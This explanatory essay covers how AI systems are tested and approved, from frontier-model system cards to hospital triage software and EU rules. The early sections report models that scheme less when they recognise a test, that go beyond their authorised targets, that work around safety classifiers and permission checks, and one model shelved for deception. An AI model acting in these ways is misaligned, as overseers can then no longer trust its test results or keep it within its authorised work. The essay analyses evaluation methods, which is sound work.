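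Weapons are harder to cover because testers have to use harmless stand-ins and exam questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models before release, found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on a set of difficult virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that this score excludes questions the model refused to answer. The score therefore measures what the model knows, not how much help an ordinary user would get. Whether such knowledge amounts to an ability to make a weapon is a question of construct validity.

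A test can also become saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell within the range it associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sound, but the second would equally be a reason to doubt a reassuring score, so readers should check whether developers apply such caveats to those scores too.

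### Getting the model to do its best

OpenAI runs its capability tests at the highest reasoning effort to get what it calls "an upper bound of capabilities". Testers often also remove the safeguards, so in some ways they get more out of a model than a criminal would. But the result is an upper bound only for the methods the testers tried. Developers usually have weeks to test a model, and millions of users then have months to find better prompts and tools.

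The testers' instructions matter too. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas using a version of the model without safeguards. It told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, the kind someone without specialist knowledge would write. Turner quotes their report that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is useful evidence about an amateur's first attempts, but less so about a microbiologist who already has an idea and wants help with the details.

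In other cases, the developer tests a model in one mode but also sells it in another. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, and xAI writes that it tested the single-agent mode unless the card states otherwise. If several agents can do more together than one can alone, those scores understate what the product can do.

### Does the model behave the same in use?

Some models act differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the difference as

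$$\text{ED} = P_T - P_D$$

where P_T is the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions and P_D is the rate in ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the developer considers up to 10 per cent in use acceptable. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when conditions look like a test, the rate in use is 25 per cent. The model has passed the test and broken the limit.

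More tests of the same kind won't reveal this. Mixing test-like and ordinary conditions doesn't help either if the developer reports only the average. A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other gets the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The developer has to measure misbehaviour in each setting separately and compare the rates.

As Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, a test in which a model does something dangerous proves that it can do it, even if the model recognised the test. Claims that a behaviour stays below some rate are more vulnerable, especially if the model could suppress the behaviour, and a developer needs such claims for a rule-out finding. Anthropic accepts part of this objection. Its *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

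The developer's choice of settings can also create a difference between testing and use. OpenAI runs safety tests, such as those on forbidden content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use its models that way. The results are informative about ordinary chats but may not hold for an agent that reasons for an hour.

### Which safeguards did they test?

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic tests Mythos to see what the model can do and Fable to see what the public will get, and notes which one it used. Its description of Mythos varies. In the card's summary, Mythos has "more permissive safeguards", but in a later page on methods it has none.

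The choice affects the scores. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a developer's blog post, notes a gap of 5.1 points between the two on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable's score by that much on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When the safeguards block a request, another model can take over, and paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on that fallback model. A customer therefore gets a system of several models, and its safety may depend on the weakest of them.

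SecureBio found a larger problem in OpenAI's safeguards. One of its tests consists of requests for help getting dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and adds separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous exchanges. With the classifiers off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent of the test's requests. Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused 100 per cent.

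Every version with the full safeguards, including the early ones, also refused 100 per cent. Someone who had tested only the finished product would have seen a perfect score and missed the fault. The inner layer matters because attackers sometimes get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch the classifiers off for trusted customers.

### Three hundred clean trials

Like the Utah pilot's clean safety record, a test with no failures still leaves room for some. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which n independent trials would all come out clean only 5 per cent of the time:

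$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests. To lower the upper bound on that rate to one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. If OpenAI had run 100 trials of each model, the improvement would be clear, but Astra's true rate could still be about 3 per cent. OpenAI (2026) cautions in Astra's card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

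The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If a developer writes ten prompts and rewords each one 30 times, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than ten, and ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent. The trials must resemble actual use, but attackers don't pick their requests at random. If a safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time, someone who makes 69 independent attempts has an even chance of getting through. A company that bans suspicious accounts can stop such attempts early, so an attacker's chance against the whole system may be lower.

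Monitoring real use can find behaviour that small tests miss. Anthropic reports that monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses. At that rate, a test with 300 trials would have at most a 3 per cent chance of detecting a single case.

### How a card supports other decisions

Developers use one model's results to support the release of the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, argues that the model has no new worrying properties and is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated a very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 similarly argues that the model does not advance the company's "capability frontier". This saves work and is often right. But in August, a few weeks after the Opus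 5 comparison had relied on the very low rating, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk to low because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, allows this kind of reasoning. A developer that signs the code does not have to use independent outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been fully assessed. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. The reference model plays the same role as a predicate device, and a mistake about it can likewise carry over to every model compared with it.

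A developer can also use conversations with one model to predict how a later model will behave with its own users. OpenAI used people's conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534 per cent of outputs from the later GPT-5.4 Thinking would comply with the company's harassment policy. Real conversations are a better source than invented ones, but this level of precision depends on people asking the new model for the same things. Even if the estimate is exact, about 466 in a million outputs would violate the policy.

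Developers can add new products to an existing model card. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Fortune reported in December that these agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request. OpenAI describes them as built on existing abilities, which is true of the model. But an agent that acts all day with access to someone's bank account and inbox is a different use from a chat, and the original tests support that use only to the extent that they included that kind of work.

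Anthropic's tests also serve regulators, through the Frontier Compliance Framework it uses to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code. Customers mostly see the launch announcement, which lists a few scores in a table. Reuel's *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* gives the example of an 87 per cent score on GPQA, which Anthropic presented as "graduate level reasoning" although the test covers only three sciences.

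### A model that failed

In September 2026 OpenAI provided good evidence that test results can stop a release, even though a model card can look as if it was written after the decision. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

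Delaying a flagship model is expensive for a company with close rivals, so this was a serious decision. A bad result caused the delay, which means the scores were there for more than reassurance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from the same generation that the company did go ahead with.

Developers normally publish a model card when they release a model, so outsiders mostly see results that were good enough for release. If OpenAI published the shelved model's scores beside those of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released seven weeks later, readers could see where the company sets its threshold for release.

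### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers have usually worked quickly and remotely. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, reported the missing refusals on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio chose its own methods and found a fault that OpenAI fixed, which is a good result for 18 days' work, but it had little time to look for faults that were more unusual or took longer to find.

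Both companies have since given some outside assessors access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines an agreed set of topics and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

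Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Their access is similar, but a bank examiner reports to an authority that can restrict or close the bank, while METR can only tell people what it found. Its findings can still matter because they give outsiders something besides Anthropic's word to argue from. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but Mowshowitz used METR's estimate to argue that it had.

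Better access does not make the tests easier to design. METR reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models can now complete half of its software tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours of skilled human work. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months. To rule out an ability, testers need tasks that a model fails, and such tasks take longer and longer to write and to try out on people. Timing one skilled person on each of 300 tasks of 27 hours would take 8,100 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and models would keep improving during that time.

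## Keeping an approval within its evidence

Testers can't write tasks fast enough to cover everything a system might do, but an institution can limit its approval to what they tested. A bounded authorisation names the task, population, setting, threshold and version it covers, and lapses when any of them changes. Utah's phased pilot came fairly close to this, with its list of drugs and its rules for physician review.

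Trial methodologists already recommend something similar. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments in which randomly chosen people get an AI system and others don't. It advises researchers to fix the model version for the length of the study. It also advises them to state the population, task, organisation and AI set-up for which their findings should hold, and what further evidence would extend them. An approving body could copy that statement into its approval almost unchanged.

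### A triage tool approved twice

In an invented example, a hospital buys a program that reads a nurse's first notes in the emergency department and scores how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The hospital sees 150 patients a day, 3 per cent of them urgent. In the vendor's test, the program flagged 90 per cent of urgent patients and 15 per cent of the others. The board's minutes would usually record the approval in one line: "The board approves the triage program, which is 85 per cent accurate, for the emergency department."

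A bounded approval would take about half a page.

| Item | What the board approves |
|---|---|
| Task | Staff move flagged patients to the front of the queue. They may not use a low score to make anyone wait longer. |
| Population | Adults who walk in. The approval excludes children, pregnant women and people who arrive by ambulance. |
| Setting | The main emergency department, where a nurse measures every patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure within 15 minutes. |
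| Threshold | A score of 0.30 or more. |
| Version | 4.2. |
| Evidence | The program flagged 90 per cent of urgent patients at two other hospitals, and 124 of 140 here. |
| End | After 12 months, or when any of the first five items changes. The program then keeps scoring patients, but staff don't see the scores until somebody has repeated the check. |
| Person responsible | The head of emergency medicine, who can switch the program off at any time. |

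Suppose a year later the hospital is short of staff, and managers start sending patients with low scores to a slower queue. The one-line approval allows this. The program misses one urgent patient in ten, so about 160 urgent patients a year would go to the slower queue. The original test had found the same miss rate, but the misses did less harm when a nurse could still move those patients forward.

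The list can't include every change. If something as minor as a new carpet ended the approval, staff would soon ignore the whole document. The 12-month limit partly makes up for any important change the list leaves out, because it forces a new check even when nobody has noticed one.

### A written argument

The board could also ask for a document that connects each claim about the program to its evidence. In Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, this document is an "evaluation contract", a specification of the assumptions that let data from a system in use support a claim about it. The evaluator starts with the claim and then works out what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data the system happens to produce. The contract has five parts, which for the triage program might look like this:

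- **The capability.** "Urgent" means that the patient needed a doctor within ten minutes. Admission to intensive care is easier to count, but it leaves out patients whom quick treatment saved from getting worse.
- **The exposure.** The rate is a share of all urgent patients who walked in, not a number of complaints.
- **The domain.** The claim covers adults at this hospital.
- **The capture.** Some patients go home before anyone examines them. The contract states how the evaluator counts them.
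- **The governance.** The hospital holds the records and calculates the result, and the vendor can see the method.

Lin, Guo and colleagues intend the contract for comparisons, such as whether nurses do better with the program than without it. The safety case, an older method, is a structured argument that a single system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's numbered claims about its models closely resemble a safety case.

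Either document takes weeks of skilled work. The evaluation contract is still only a concept, as its inventors acknowledge, and they leave it to others to turn it into working procedures. Safety cases have a longer record, but they can fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the danger was missing from the safety case, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades. One accident can't show how many others safety cases have prevented, but it shows that people can write a safety case after already deciding that the aircraft is safe.

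### Why compliance data may not answer the question

Lin, Guo and colleagues take their main example from self-driving cars. California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when a car stopped driving itself and a person took over. The state collected the reports to describe each company's testing, not to rank the companies.

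Suppose one company reports 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles and another reports 50. The first may have better software, or it may have driven on quiet suburban roads while the second drove downtown. The second may also have told its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, in which case ranking companies by disengagements would place the more careful one lower. The reports also left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

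Crash reports have different gaps. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, several reports can describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they learn about their crashes. The reports also don't include the miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to look worse.

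The robotaxi company Waymo has published a better comparison, which sets its crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver against estimates for human drivers. This accounts for mileage, but the result still depends on whether the human estimates fit the same kinds of roads and conditions. The comparison also provides very little evidence about deaths. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused about 0.09 deaths over that distance. A company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

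Only Waymo had the detailed mileage, so outsiders could not have done the study without its help. Lin, Guo and colleagues accept this kind of involvement, provided the company discloses its methods and others can check them. Embedding assessors at AI companies is one attempt to give them access while keeping them independent.

Lin, Guo and colleagues also recommend deciding what to record before a system goes into use. Our hospital should store the scores of patients the program did not flag, because those records show what it missed. If nobody saves them, the hospital will have the same problem as the US Army after the Gulf War, when most Patriot units had no recordings to check.

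### Checking at the place of use

The 140 urgent patients in the approval came from a silent trial. The program scored every adult who walked in, but staff did not see the scores, and doctors later recorded which patients had been urgent. Silent trials put no patient at risk, because everyone gets the usual care.

The cost is mostly time. To measure a sensitivity of about 90 per cent to within five points either way, the hospital needs n urgent patients, where

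$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

If 3 per cent of patients are urgent, that means about 4,600 visits. Our hospital would see that many in a month, while a rural one with 20 visits a day would need almost eight months. Several small hospitals could pool their patients if they are similar enough.

The Epic sepsis model did much worse in the University of Michigan's test than its developer had reported. This is good evidence that local checks find problems, but it doesn't show how often they would change a hospital's decision. Local checks may be needed most outside the United States. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that FDA clearance often opens the way to sales abroad, including in poorer countries where nobody has tested the device on local patients.

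### Phased release with a stopping rule

A silent trial can't show how nurses will behave once they see the scores. The hospital could therefore decide in advance what results would be good enough, begin with one shift, and extend the program only if that shift achieves them.

Suppose the board decides to stop if the program misses ten or more of the first 50 urgent patients.

| Program's true sensitivity | Chance that the rule stops it |
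|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 84 per cent |

The rule rarely stops a program that performs as claimed, and usually stops a bad one. It has a roughly even chance of stopping a program in between. A board that wanted a rule that better separates good programs from bad ones would have to wait for more urgent patients. If 3 per cent of visits are urgent, even 50 such patients would take about 1,700 visits.

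There is little evidence that such rules improve outcomes, though the police forecasting programs in Los Angeles and Chicago had no such rule and ran for years without evidence of a benefit.

### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring is harder when a program affects the outcomes used to score it. Suppose the triage program flags a woman with an early infection, a doctor sees her at once, and antibiotics keep her out of intensive care. Her record shows a flagged patient who never became seriously ill, which looks like a false alert. The program can therefore seem to get worse because it helps patients.

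Doctors can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of files and judging how urgent each patient was on arrival. However, only about one in 275 of the patients our program does not flag is urgent, so a doctor who read 300 of their files would find roughly one missed case. Checking everyone who later went to intensive care takes less work, but it overlooks patients who waited too long and recovered anyway.

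Hospitals can also watch for data drift, a change over time in the patients or measurements that a program receives. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing AI in health care, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance discusses plans for detecting it. A sudden jump in the share of flagged patients is a warning sign that is easy to monitor. A steady share is less informative, because the program could be flagging the same number of people but choosing the wrong ones.

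On 3 December 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit that works on health care safety, announced a contract from the FDA to monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) reports that hospitals across the country will contribute 12 months of data, that ECRI will test some devices in its laboratory, and that a public website will show the results. The project could fill a real gap in information, but it has no results yet. The hospitals that join will probably have the best data staff, and they may also use AI most carefully.

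For hospitals that don't want to wait, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, recommends deciding early how they would notice a failing device and who may switch it off (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). Both questions are much easier to answer before a purchase than during an incident, when patients are waiting.

### Approving updates in advance

If every update ended an approval, makers would either stop improving their programs or send regulators a new application for each update. The FDA avoids this with the predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker carry out agreed changes without applying again. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will test them, and assess their effects. Reviewers examine the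 plan with the original application. Other changes may still need a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse than it in subgroups of patients. No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data.

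The fixed targets are the most valuable part because they prevent the gradual slippage seen in the chain of fracture programs, no matter how many updates follow. This holds at least for patients like those in the test data.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had such a plan, and 15 of those were in radiology. The plans suit narrow programs whose makers know roughly what they will change. The maker of a program built on somebody else's general-purpose model may not know what the next version will do.

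A plan also binds only the maker and the regulator. A hospital that approved version 4.2 may receive version 4.3 overnight. Its contract should require notice of updates and let it keep the old version while it repeats the silent trial.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will make sellers of high-risk systems declare accuracy and its limits. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out these duties:

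- The instructions for use must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it.
- They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy a user can expect and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.
- An organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions and monitor how the system works. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative.
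- An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to one that gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

Together these duties come close to a bounded authorisation. The second is especially useful because it makes the seller write down some of the assumptions under which a test result transfers. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, and a seller who has never tested a program on children may not know of any problem to declare.

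None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them.

| Systems | When the duties begin |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including hiring and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
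| Systems intended for public authorities, even if already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems is understandable, since their makers couldn't have known the rules. It also gives a company a reason to sell before the deadline and then avoid major improvements.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Providers still lack an agreed European standard for measuring the accuracy they will have to declare. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments only postponed the underlying problem, which is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

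### The cost of waiting

Strict matching between test and use can keep out a system that is better than current practice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. A surgeons' white paper, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, makes a similar point about updates and calls for good change control plans so that improvements aren't delayed. Strict matching is hardest on places where systems are rarely tested. The rural hospital may never find a test on patients like its own, but the triage its nurses do now has probably never been tested either.

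The harm of waiting belongs in the comparison. Suppose the triage program works at a given hospital with probability p, and staff then catch b more urgent patients a month than they do now. If it doesn't work there, they miss h more a month, perhaps because they trust it too much. The hospital can start at once, or first run a silent trial for T months that reliably shows which is the case. If it starts at once, a failure goes unnoticed for M months. The trial saves more patients than it costs when

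$$p\,b\,T < (1-p)\,h\,M$$

These examples assume that b and h are equal. If p is 80 per cent and nobody would notice a failure for three years, a trial of up to nine months is worth the delay, so even the rural hospital's eight-month trial is just short enough. If p is 95 per cent, the limit falls to just under two months, and the rural hospital should start without the trial. It should also do so if p is 80 per cent but good monitoring would reveal a failure within six months, because the limit is then six weeks.

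The objection is right about some cases, so the evidence required should depend on the case. A hospital can start sooner if it can detect failures quickly, but it should check for longer if its staff can't see the errors, as the FDA found with mammography software. The Chamber itself supports setting evidence requirements by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output would do. A program that only moves people forward in a queue would then need less evidence than one that sends them home.

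Limiting an approval can also speed it up, because a narrow claim needs less evidence than a broad one. Our hospital can start with adults while it collects data on children. The rural hospital can approve the program while stating openly that this use is untested, give its reason and set a review date, which would be more honest than citing an 85 per cent score obtained elsewhere.

The weak point is that p and h are mostly guesses. Surveys of past local checks could give a rough value for p by showing how often a program that passed elsewhere also passed on site. Estimating h is harder because it depends on how well staff do without the program, which many institutions have never measured.

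### Could a better procedure hide the same problem?

A half-page approval with eight items looks more responsible than a one-line approval, even if nobody checks the items. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that organisations will adopt the new format and carry on as before, and the Nimrod's safety case shows that this can happen where lives are at stake. The longer approval may make things worse, because a critic who would have challenged the single line may assume that experts have dealt with everything.

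The strongest reply is that outsiders can see when a bounded approval is broken. If the approval covers version 4.2 and the screen shows 5.0, a nurse or a patient's lawyer can point to the mismatch without knowing any statistics. Nobody can breach an approval that just says "for the emergency department". This check works only if the approval is public, or at least available to the people who use the program.

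A board can also check whether its procedure works. It could count how many approvals have lapsed, and a count of zero after several years of updates would be suspicious. It could also submit a file with a deliberate mismatch for review, such as one with test data from a children's hospital, and see whether anyone objects.

It is still unclear whether bounded approvals keep systems to tested uses better than ordinary approvals do, but a study would cost little. A hospital group could randomly assign the two kinds of approval to its next 40 software purchases. A year later, auditors would count how many of the programs were in use with a version, threshold or patient group that nobody had tested.
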